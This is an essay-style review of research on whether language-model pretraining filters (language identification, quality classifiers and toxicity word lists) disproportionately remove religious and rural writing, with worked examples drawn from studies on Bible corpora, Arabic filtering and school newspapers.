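Missionaries translate to reach people who do not share their faith, and Protestants in particular hold that people should have scripture in their own language. Not every religion has this motive. Hinduism and Judaism do not seek converts, and Muslims traditionally give the Arabic text of the Quran a special status.

*Targum* (2026) describes a Bible corpus from Johns Hopkins University that covers more than 1,600 languages. Jehovah's Witnesses publish in more than 1,000 languages, including some with almost no other digital text, according to *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026). These religious publishers put their translations online in a consistent format, and few other organisations write for so many small audiences.

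Bibles are also convenient for research because the verse numbers show which passages in two languages correspond. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) calls them a "resource of last resort" and warns that their vocabulary, register and grammar differ substantially from conversation and news. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a paper on translation for Guinea-Bissau Creole, describes Jehovah's Witness magazines as less formal than the Bible and notes that they discuss money, transport and relationships. The researchers had 29,876 passages from the Bible but only about 7,100 from the magazines.

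A corpus like this is poor evidence of what the language's speakers believe. Many are Christians who may use the translation daily as a sacred text, but the corpus contains none of their own sermons, prayers or testimonies. For those who follow an Indigenous religion, it contains another faith's scripture and perhaps nothing of their own, since much of their religion may exist in ceremonies and spoken stories that no crawler can collect. The mismatch is probably greatest where the text comes from the Jehovah's Witnesses, a small denomination in most countries.

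### Language identification and the Bible

The tools that sort pages by language can reinforce the dominance of scripture. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, a language identifier that recognises about 1,880 languages. For many of them, the only clean training text came from the Bible. Penedo and colleagues give this as one reason for FineWeb2's lack of variety, alongside the shortage of text online. An identifier trained on scripture in a language may well assign lower confidence to a football report or a joke.

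FineWeb2 also sets a separate minimum confidence for each language:

minimum = median confidence − one standard deviation

The minimum confidence is the median minus one standard deviation, but it can't go below 0.3 or above 0.9. If most pages in a language are Bible chapters, with a median confidence of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the minimum is 0.85. The filter would then remove a forum post with a confidence of 0.70, which would have passed the fixed minimum of 0.5 used for CC-100. The method has a clear advantage for languages that scripture does not dominate. In Swahili, a minimum of about 0.3 gave the best model, and even that removed almost 65% of the data.

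FineWeb2 then adapts several of its rules on form to each language by measuring what is normal in that language's Wikipedia, or in GlotLID's training text if there is no Wikipedia. In some languages, the Bible may therefore be the reference for what an ordinary page looks like.

Nobody appears to have measured how much everyday writing this removes. The team released a version of FineWeb2 from before the quality filters, so researchers could compare the Bible's share before and after filtering. But that version had already been through language identification, so the comparison would miss pages lost at that stage.

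### Arabic and rules designed for English

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but it makes up only about 0.5% of web data. It is also the language of the Quran and Muslim prayer, so a filter that misjudges Arabic could affect a great deal of religious writing.

In *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute show how a length rule can reject good Arabic text. The rule, which they attribute to C4, rejects any page with fewer than three paragraphs of at least 200 characters. They give the example of a high-quality Arabic article that fails because only one paragraph is long enough. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so the same content takes fewer characters than it would with every vowel written. A short prayer or a brief answer from a religious scholar could easily fail as well. The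 team does not report how many good pages the rule removes, so the example shows only that the error occurs.

Kudugunta and colleagues applied the same rule to lines of text in all their languages before the audit. The corpus they inspected may therefore have been missing religious writing in short lines, even where it was full of Bible text.

*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a recent family of Arabic models, provides a stronger measurement by comparing the developers' default filters with settings adapted to each source. For Arabic written in Latin letters, which is common in informal messages, the defaults removed 100% of documents. After the developers switched off three rules, including one that requires enough Arabic script, the filters removed 4.6%. The default rules would therefore have removed religious posts written this way, along with posts on any other subject.

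The version before *Jais 2* (2026) had already moved towards milder filtering. *Jais 2* stopped rejecting documents for small amounts of noise and removed only those that were mostly noise. It also added a hand-picked collection of religious texts with their interpretations. Such collections can make up for lost scripture and commentary, but probably not for lost conversations among ordinary believers.

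Developers working in Arabic also filter text with classifiers and perplexity. Abbas and colleagues removed the 5% of text with the highest perplexity under a model trained on Arabic Wikipedia. That model reflects modern standard Arabic, so classical religious prose might well have higher perplexity, though the team did not test this. They then trained an Arabic version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier on a million ratings by the large model Qwen. It reproduced the ratings with about 70% accuracy.

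Many of the errors behind the 70% accuracy may not affect which pages survive, because the team removed only pages rated 0 or 1. Confusing a 3 with a 4, for example, makes no difference. The cutoff removed only about 20% of the Arabic data and is much more lenient than FineWeb-Edu's, so a devotional page with some educational content has a better chance of surviving.

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) compares human judgements with those of three classifiers, each trained on different examples of good and bad text. The table shows their results on 52 hand-labelled pages, half of them good. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and error scores.

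| Examples of good text | Examples of bad text | Good pages recognised | Bad pages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Deduplicated crawl text | 2 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Wikipedia and two other Arabic collections | Raw crawl text | 9 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | Raw crawl text from a different extraction tool | 25 of 26 | 4 of 26 |

The first classifier would have thrown away nearly every good page. Wikipedia alone may be too narrow a model of good Arabic, but the classifiers' bad examples also differed, so the test does not isolate the cause. The test also used only 52 pages, too few to show how the classifiers treat any particular subject.

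The team then built its own educational classifier and found that the scores depended partly on the language of the prompt. Qwen gave lower scores when FineWeb-Edu's rubric was in Arabic than when it was in English, and the team chose the English version.

This filtering improved scores only modestly. Small models trained on raw Arabic text averaged 33.61% on ten tests. Rules adapted from English raised the average to only 33.65%, deduplication brought it to 34.03%, and the educational classifier to 34.70%. Repeated runs with the final dataset varied by about 0.35 points, so the 0.04-point gain from the rules alone is indistinguishable from chance.

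Neither the Fanar team nor the Tahakom team gives a separate figure for how its filters affected religious text. Abbas and colleagues scored religious text separately when they compared seven English-to-Arabic translation systems. Every system scored lower on the Bible (3 to 7.9) than it did on average (10.1 to 17.0). Performance on ordinary text did not reliably predict performance on scripture, which is a good reason to check filters separately on religious text too.

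Classifier filtering is spreading to more languages. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) filtered FineWeb2 in 20 languages, using exam questions and chatbot-style instructions as examples of good text. This standard favours well-structured, knowledge-rich pages, so any displacement of believers' own writing could extend to languages such as Arabic, Indonesian and Polish.

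### Scripture as convenient data

The abundance of Bible translations raises ethical as well as statistical questions. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) argues that language researchers treat scripture as ordinary data and ignore its meaning and history. He searched the field's main archive of papers for "bible" and got at least 1,920 results. Of 88 relevant papers he examined, 48% concerned Indigenous languages. Researchers who described the Bible mostly praised its availability, size and number of translations, and seldom mentioned that it was religious.

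Part of his argument is that scripture expresses moral beliefs and that models tend to reproduce the values in their training text. He also objects to researchers reusing translations that missionaries often made to win converts. Some of these translations come from a history in which missions made schooling or health care conditional on conversion. A project meant to preserve an Indigenous language could then help an outside religion displace the culture it belongs to. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) reports a conflict in Zoquipan, Mexico, that began when Christians there used a Bible translated by SIL International, an American Bible translation organisation.

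Religious publishers may themselves object to the use of their text. Masakhane, an African research network, trained translation systems on text from the Jehovah's Witnesses until lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright. The network then asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

Researchers have used scripture for decades, which suggests that their profession accepts the practice. Hutchinson argues that this acceptance would carry more weight if the profession had a longer habit of examining its own ethics and included more of the people affected.

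For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), Meta's researchers trained speech systems on readings of the New Testament. They consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for this use, though they said the same was not true of every religion's scripture. The researchers also found little religious bias in the output of their speech recognition models.

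This defence answers only part of the criticism. Christian ethicists can judge whether Christians would take offence, but they can't consent for communities whose religions the missions tried to replace. The bias result is reassuring for speech recognition, where a system mainly writes down what someone said, but it is much weaker evidence about models that compose their own answers.

Hutchinson asks researchers to discuss the ethics openly, state their own religious standpoint and consult the communities concerned, but he does not call for a ban on using religious texts. He acknowledges that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and that the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted mission Christianity in their own way. Excluding all religious text could therefore override a community's wishes, just as careless use can.

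Researchers who work on Indigenous languages differ on whether to use religious text. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) accepts Bible text for early experiments but treats it as potentially "toxic" data, unsuitable for a working system unless the community explicitly agrees. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excludes religious text and uses other works with their writers' consent. That approach requires other texts and people to collect them. For the FineWeb2 languages whose corpora are almost entirely biblical, removing scripture would leave hardly any text.

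## Do toxicity filters mistake religious language for abuse?

Toxicity filters sometimes mistake religious language for abuse. Researchers have found near-maximum toxicity scores for a biblical food law and the inscription on a church bell, and C4's word list would reject the Ten Commandments in the King James translation. But nobody seems to have measured how often such errors happen on ordinary religious web pages. The toxicity filters that researchers have tested also remove much less text than quality filters.

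### How a religious word comes to count as abuse

A toxicity classifier learns which words are more common in comments that people have labelled abusive than in those labelled harmless. The names of frequently insulted groups are common in abusive comments, so the classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training comments, of which 1,000 are abusive. The word "Muslim" appears in 50 of the abusive comments (5%) and in 50 of the 9,000 harmless ones (0.56%), so it is nine times as common in abuse. A simple classifier starts with the overall odds of abuse and multiplies them by this ratio:

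odds of abuse = (1,000 / 9,000) × (5% / 0.56%) = 1/9 × 9 = 1

If the other words are neutral, the filter gives the sentence "My Muslim neighbour lent me a ladder" odds of 1, or a 50% probability, of being abusive. Without the word "Muslim", the probability would be about 10%. The error comes from the training comments, which contain many quarrels about Muslims and few in which Muslims chat about their lives. If the developer added 400 harmless comments containing the word, the ratio for "Muslim" would fall to about 1 and the error would nearly disappear.

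Modern classifiers consider context, but they still make this mistake. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on news-site comments rated by different groups of Americans. They then estimated how often each classifier scored an abusive comment without a given identity word as more toxic than a harmless comment containing that word. The classifier trained on ratings from a control group, whose members were neither African American nor LGBTQ, did worse on this test for "muslim", "gay", "queer" and "homosexual". Classifiers trained on ratings from African American or LGBTQ people did better on "muslim". The size of the error therefore depends partly on who labels the comments, although the test sentences were artificial.

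### A word list that rejects the Ten Commandments

Word lists need no training, but they ignore context. C4's filter removes any page that contains even one match with its list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that "ass" and "sex" were among the list's five most frequent matches in a sample of web text. "Ass" is the King James Bible's word for a donkey. The tenth commandment forbids coveting a neighbour's ass, and Jesus rides one into Jerusalem. A page quoting either passage in that translation should therefore fail C4's rule, as should a priest's article about sex and marriage.

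Another list, derived from the hate-speech database Hatebase, has "slave" and "married to" among its most frequent matches. Many modern Bibles use "slave" in Paul's letters, and a parish history could easily contain "married to". These examples are inferred from the words on the lists, and nobody seems to have counted how many religious pages the lists filter out because of such words.

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 pages rejected by C4's list and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, infant care and religion. The list clearly removes some harmless religious pages, but the clusters cannot show whether it removes religious pages at a higher rate than pages on other subjects.

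The same team tested 22 patterns for identity words, including "muslim", "jewish" and "christian". For each one they calculated pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a removal occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

A positive value means that the filter removes pages with the word more often than average. Dodge and colleagues found the highest values for words about sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", rather than for the names of religions. When they read a sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage, a subject churches write about a great deal. A church's statement on gay marriage is therefore probably at greater risk from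 its subject than from the word "Christian", whether the church approves or disapproves.

The list also removed 42% of pages that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. It could therefore remove informal writing from Black churches that contains nothing objectionable about religion. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for long web pages are rough.

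### Scripture that scores 0.99

The most direct evidence about scripture comes from *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). While preparing Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain books and newspapers mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, the researchers tried existing toxicity classifiers on it. The classifiers gave high toxicity scores to passages from the Bible. They gave 0.99 out of 1 to a passage from Deuteronomy that forbids eating animals that have died naturally and boiling a young goat in its mother's milk, and tells the Israelites to eat their tithe before God.

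Arnett and colleagues suggest that archaic language may be the cause. The classifier was trained on modern online text, where words such as "thou" and "dieth" are rare, and classifiers are often unreliable on text unlike their training examples. If they are right, the problem would affect the King James Bible, old prayer books and hymns much more than modern sermons.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Individual words could also be responsible. Arnett and colleagues thought the classifier overreacted to "fear" and "army" in a harmless old newspaper page, and the Deuteronomy passage contains "fear", "dieth" and "alien". Scoring the same verses in a modern translation would help distinguish the two explanations.

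Arnett and colleagues also cite a French text about a bell in the church of St-Pierre at Blainville, whose 1753 inscription thanks God for victory in a lawsuit. The text scored 0.97, which they attribute to the foreign language, the many capital letters and the garbled characters left by scanning. Such scoring errors may have nothing to do with religion, but they will still affect a lot of religious text because so much old writing is religious.

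The researchers chose these examples from the texts with the highest scores, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Harmless texts on other subjects also scored high, including a page that combined management advice, a baking powder advertisement and news of a census.

Whether a passage is harmless can also depend on the definition of harm. The Deuteronomy passage lets the Israelites give or sell the forbidden meat to foreigners because the Israelites are "an holy people" (King James Version). Few readers would call this abuse, but when Arnett and colleagues rated texts by hand for religious bias, they looked for the promotion of beliefs about religious superiority, among other things. Many faiths teach that they alone are true, or that God chose their people. A filter that removed such teaching might be applying its definition correctly, and believers would then object to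 the definition rather than to the classifier's accuracy.

Arnett and colleagues built their own classifier for old texts. It scores five kinds of harm, including religious discrimination, from 0 to 3 and adds up the scores. A large language model rewrites texts that total 7 or more, and those in the middle range get a content warning. A text that scores 3 for religion and 0 for everything else would get a warning and stay in the corpus unchanged. This approach is much less drastic than deleting texts, but a scripture that scored 7 or more would lose its original wording.

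### "Muslim" in flagged text

The best figures for a modern religious identity word come from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained others on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic. Their strictest version dropped every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of C4.

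The researchers had the models continue snippets of web text and scored the results with Perspective. They counted a text as flagged if it scored above 0.5.

| Word | Share of the standard model's flagged texts | Share of the most strictly filtered model's flagged texts |
|---|---|---|
| "muslim" | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| "gay" | 4.1% | 30.2% |

Filtering cut the number of flagged texts, and a larger share of those that remained were flagged by mistake. The share mentioning Muslims could therefore have risen even if the filtered model wrote no more about Muslims and was no more hostile towards them. Suppose the standard model produced 1,000 flagged texts, 39 of which mentioned Muslims. If filtering cut the total to 300 and left 35 mentioning Muslims, the share would rise from 3.9% to 11.7% even though the number fell slightly.

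Human ratings support this reading. Once strong measures against toxicity were in place, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One harmless-looking text, a description of a beer, scored 0.90. One of the researchers also checked 50 flagged texts, apparently ones mentioning "gay", and judged 32% to be harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

Welbl and colleagues report no such check for "muslim". Some of the flagged texts may well have been real abuse of Muslims, so the 11.7% is not an error rate. It was also measured on text written by models, whereas pretraining filters are applied to web pages. The figures do show that Perspective disproportionately flags text mentioning Muslims, as the researchers conclude, and a developer who filtered web pages with the same classifier could expect a similar bias.

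### How much text toxicity filters remove

Even a badly biased filter does limited damage if it removes little text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 100,000 English documents. They looked for sentences that name people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped those people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table gives the lowest and highest removal rates among the four groups.

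| Filter | Type | Mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Toxicity | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Hatebase word list | Toxicity | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Perspective API | Toxicity | 0.11% to 0.13% |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | Toxicity | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| profanity-check, a classifier used for The Pile | Toxicity | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Classifier with Wikipedia as its reference corpus | Quality | 11.2% to 17.2% |
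| Classifier with Reddit-linked pages as its reference corpus | Quality | 33.1% to 44.6% |

The toxicity filters removed roughly 0.1% to 4% of the mentions, and the quality filters 11% to 45%. If religious text follows the same pattern, quality filters remove far more of it than toxicity filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test this, because none of their groups was religious. People with Wikidata entries are mostly public figures, so the results are weak evidence of how filters treat writing by or about ordinary churchgoers.

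The gap between the toxicity filters and the quality classifiers is probably smaller in practice than in the table, because the toxicity filters ran on single sentences and the quality classifiers on whole documents. C4's rule removes a whole page when one word matches. If 2.3% of sentences contained a listed word and the matches fell at random, 37% of pages with 20 sentences would contain at least one. Real matches cluster on certain pages, which would make the loss smaller, but it could still be well above 2.3%. Longer pages, such as a full sermon or a chapter of scripture, are more likely to be removed under such a rule.

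Toxicity filters also disagree with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Perspective flagged 459 sentences in the comparison, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. A prayer that fails one filter may easily pass another, so the classifier used for a particular corpus may not make the errors that Arnett and colleagues found.

Quality filters remove more text than toxicity filters, but they can't replace them. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those the toxicity filters flagged. The one based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Developers who want to remove abuse therefore still need a separate toxicity filter, despite any errors it makes.

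It is hard to know which of these filters the largest companies use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filtering for several well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The open filters' mistakes with religious language may or may not have affected those models' training data.

### Would people keep the flagged text?

If human readers would keep most of what a filter flags, the filter is probably too strict. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters: C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers during chatbot use. Two annotators read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decided whether they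 would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and the filters are more likely to be wrong about such sentences, so these figures don't mean that the filters are wrong nearly nine times out of ten in general. The two annotators, both linguistics undergraduates working as interns, gave the same answer 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance because most answers were "keep". Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

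The annotators' task also differed from a toxicity filter's. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. One annotator worried that removing an advertisement for call girls would leave sex workers unrepresented. Someone can want to keep a sentence in a corpus even if they find it offensive. A devout annotator might also have made quite different choices.

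The audit covered gender and region, and the researchers leave religion for future work. The gender results show how much a filter's bias depends on its vocabulary. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The Hatebase list flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%), because its slurs don't include words connected with transgender people. A bias against one religious group under one filter would likewise be weak evidence about another group or another filter.

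Guardrails may also catch controversial opinions that pretraining filters let through. None of the four filters flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, but all three guardrails did. If filters and guardrails treat religious opinions the same way, a model could be pretrained on a sermon condemning homosexuality while a guardrail blocks similar words in its answers. To users, the model would then seem never to have been trained on such a sermon. Stranisci and colleagues did not test this with religious text.

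### Hateful religious text and disagreement about it

Some religious text is hateful, and so is some text about religion. Arnett and colleagues used a Llama model to rate old books and newspapers, then trained a classifier on some of the rated texts. Of these training texts, 12.2% had some degree of religious bias, and only violence was more common. The rate in the whole collection is lower, because they deliberately included a large share of biased texts in the training set, but a filter that ignored religion would still miss a lot of prejudice.

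Existing filters miss a good deal of harmful text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels distinguish "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it neutrally.

| Pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
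| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

In C4 and FineWeb, filtering lowered the share of toxic sexual pages but not the share of pages promoting hate or violence. The total amount of hateful text must still have fallen, because these corpora discard so much of the crawl. The share of neutral discussion of hate and violence, which might include a mosque's account of an attack on it, more than doubled, so the filters don't seem to remove every page that touches on a sensitive subject.

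The figures for hate are the least certain. On a test set labelled by experts, the GPT-4o prompt found only 61% of the pages about hate and violence, and 27% of the pages it put in that category did not belong there. It often confused reports of hateful statements with the statements themselves. A difference between 0.2% and 0.3% could come from such errors.

These labels also leave out some of what believers find offensive. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which could offend people in cultures that regard the head as sacred. Blasphemy poses the same problem. A filter can remove too much of a community's own writing while missing the insults that hurt its members most.

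People also disagree about where religious condemnation becomes abuse. Goyal and colleagues had three groups rate the same 25,500 news-site comments, and each group gave every comment five ratings. One comment argued that a gay man who becomes a priest gives up nothing, since he never wanted a wife and family. The control group gave it no toxic ratings, but LGBTQ raters gave it four. Another comment sarcastically had Jesus exempt gay people from the command to love one's neighbour. The control group gave this one four toxic ratings, and LGBTQ raters gave it none.

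A classifier trained only on the control group's ratings would tend to keep the religious argument and remove the satire of it, while one trained only on LGBTQ raters' labels would tend to do the opposite. Perspective scored the religious argument 0.44, roughly midway between the two groups' ratings, and the satire 0.65, much closer to the control group's rating.

Disagreements this sharp are unusual. Goyal and colleagues picked these comments from the 100 with the largest differences. For 12.5% of comments, the average ratings of the LGBTQ group and the control group differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Overall, the LGBTQ group was only slightly more likely to call a comment toxic. The study had no group of religious raters, so it cannot show whether churchgoers would have agreed with the control group.

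A larger survey suggests that religious people may judge comments more strictly than others. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, but the researchers had deliberately included many borderline ones. With other factors held constant, people who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, and LGBTQ people had 1.64 times the odds. Odds 1.84 times as high would raise a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic to 44%.

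Hiring more religious raters could therefore lead to filters that remove more text, including more of the profanity and insults that religious people may find especially offensive. It might also protect scripture and sermons, if religious raters recognise them as harmless where others do not. Kumar and colleagues asked about comments in general, so their result doesn't show whether this would happen. To find out, researchers would need to have believers of several faiths and non-believers rate the same religious pages, then train a separate filter on each group's ratings and compare what the filters remove.

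## Do quality filters score rural writing lower?

In what seems to be the only direct test, rural school newspapers scored slightly lower on a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter. The gap shrinks by more than two thirds and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how the area votes. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu or DCLM.

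It is harder to audit how filters treat rural writing than religious writing. Many church websites share a vocabulary, but few web pages show whether the writer lives in a village or a city. High schools, however, have known addresses, and public statistics describe the people who live around them.

### School newspapers under GPT-3's filter

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues collected articles from US school newspapers that used the same website template. They kept high school articles from 2010 to 2019 and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state.

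They then rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books called Books3, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit, as examples of good writing. Their examples of ordinary writing were 240 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter distinguished the two with 91.7% accuracy on new text, and they used it to give every school article a score between 0 and 1.

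To compare places, they averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression, which estimates how the average changes with one feature while the others stay the same. They could match 968 schools to the necessary statistics. The table gives results from their main regression and two versions with extra features. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Change in the school or its area | Main version | With students' race added | With Republican vote added |
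|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population, from 0% to 100% | −0.069 | −0.073 | (−0.021) |
| Share of local adults with a college degree, from 0% to 100% | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Each doubling of the median home value | 0.010 | (0.007) | (0.003) |
| Each doubling of the number of students | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Public school instead of private | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Republican vote share in 2016, from 0% to 100% | | | −0.114 |
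| Adjusted R² | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.157 |

In the main version of the analysis, a school in an entirely rural county scores 6.9 points out of 100 lower than a similar school in an entirely urban one. Most real differences are smaller. Scores are about 1 point lower in a county that is 14 percentage points more rural. They are about 1 point higher with any one of 17 percentage points more college graduates, a doubling of home values or a quadrupling of school size. Private schools score 1.5 points lower than public ones, so not every kind of advantage goes with a higher score.

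These small effects add up because they tend to occur together. For example, one school might have 250 students and be in an entirely rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in an entirely urban county, where 60% have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The main version predicts a gap of about 14 points between them, and rural location accounts for about half of it.

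The adjusted R² is 0.133, so all the features together explain only about 13% of the variation in scores between schools. Whether a school is rural is therefore a weak predictor of its newspaper's score.

### Rural location or local politics

Adding the Republican vote to the regression cuts the rural coefficient from −0.069 to −0.021. Rural counties voted heavily for Donald Trump in 2016, so the effects of the two features are hard to separate. Gururangan and colleagues prefer the version without the vote. They argue that the 2016 election was unusual, and that wealth and geography are more plausible causes than parents' politics of differences in students' writing.

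That argument is reasonable, but the data aren't enough to settle it. The result also doesn't mean that the filter detects political opinions, since the vote could stand for many other things that differ between counties. Including the vote hardly changes the overall gap between typical rural and urban places. If an entirely rural county votes 75% Republican and an entirely urban one 35%, the version with the vote predicts a gap of 6.7 points, with 4.6 attributed to voting and 2.1 to rural location.

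The rural estimate may also be less precise than it appears in the main version, because the 968 schools are in only 354 counties and schools in the same county share a single measure of how rural it is. An analysis that does not correct for this tends to overstate its precision, and the paper does not mention a correction.

Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample includes only schools that had adequate internet access, chose this website template and kept their old articles online. It probably misses the poorest and wealthiest schools, though the researchers expect the same trends would continue if those schools were included. Teachers may have edited some articles. The statistics describe the county or ZIP code around a school, and one area can contain schools with very different resources.

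The main limitation of this evidence is that it covers only one genre. Teenagers wrote these articles for a school audience, mostly in fairly standard English. Filters could score a farming forum, a village council's notices or a rancher's blog higher or lower, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of text.

### Pronouns, topics and length

To see what raises or lowers a score, Gururangan and colleagues ran a second regression on features of the text in 10,000 opinion pieces. These features explained 34% of the variation in scores, far more than the features of schools had. They compared each topic with food and restaurants.

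| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Entirely about Trump and the presidential election | +0.346 |
| Entirely about sports | +0.246 |
| Entirely about music | +0.113 |
| Entirely about Christmas, dress and holidays | −0.056 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −0.054 |
| Each doubling of length | +0.088 |

The penalty for words such as "I" and "you" was about 5 points, while pronouns such as "she" and "they" made no significant difference. The penalty would apply to most writing in which people describe their own lives or advise one another, including a lot of religious and rural writing. An interview with a graduating student about school memories and future plans scored 0.001, and a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign for Nike scored 0.99.

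These preferences could produce the rural gap even if nothing distinctively rural affects the filter's scores. The regression on schools did not include topic, pronouns or length. Among opinion pieces, an article half as long scores 8.8 points lower, which is more than the 6.9-point gap between an entirely rural county and an entirely urban one. If the same relationship held for all articles, articles from rural schools would only need to be about 42% shorter to produce that gap. The paper does not report whether they are. Rural students might also write more about school events and less about national politics, in which case their topics would be lowering their scores.

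The preferences most likely come from the reference corpus. Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas, and its coverage of those areas tends to be thinner. In OpenWebText, 75% of the documents come from 1% of the websites, and the most common sites are large news outlets such as the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. A classifier trained on this material would give high scores to long, impersonal articles about national news.

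The filter's scores also agreed poorly with human judgements of writing. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about advertising averaged 0.74, while those about travelling in a group averaged 0.05. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below prizewinning nonfiction, and even below amateur fan fiction. The filter failed to separate factually reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

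### From a lower score to a lower chance of survival

A few points could matter a good deal under GPT-3's sampling rule, which keeps a page with probability (2 − score)^−9. Suppose an urban page scores 0.20 and a rural page scores 0.069 less, or 0.131:

chance for the urban page = 1.8^−9 = 0.50%

chance for the rural page = 1.869^−9 = 0.36%

Out of 10,000 such pages from each place, the rule would keep about 50 urban pages and 36 rural ones, or about 29% fewer rural pages. With the more lenient setting that The Pile's makers chose (an exponent of 3 instead of GPT-3's 9), it would keep about 11% fewer. If the true rural effect is −0.021, as in the version that includes the vote, GPT-3's setting would keep about 10% fewer rural pages.

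This is an illustration, because the regression predicts a school's average score, whereas the rule applies to one page at a time. The rule can keep very different shares of the articles from two schools with the same average. If every article at one school scores 0.20, the rule keeps 0.5% of them. If a fifth of the articles at another school score 0.96 and the rest score 0.01, the average is still 0.20, but the rule keeps about 14%, nearly all of them high-scoring. The rural loss therefore depends mostly on how many rural pages get very high scores, which the published averages do not show.

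In the second kind of school, reducing the number of high-scoring articles enough to lower the average to 0.131 would cut the number of surviving articles by 36%. A 29% loss is therefore plausible for an entirely rural county, but it has not been measured.

### Do newer filters have the same preferences?

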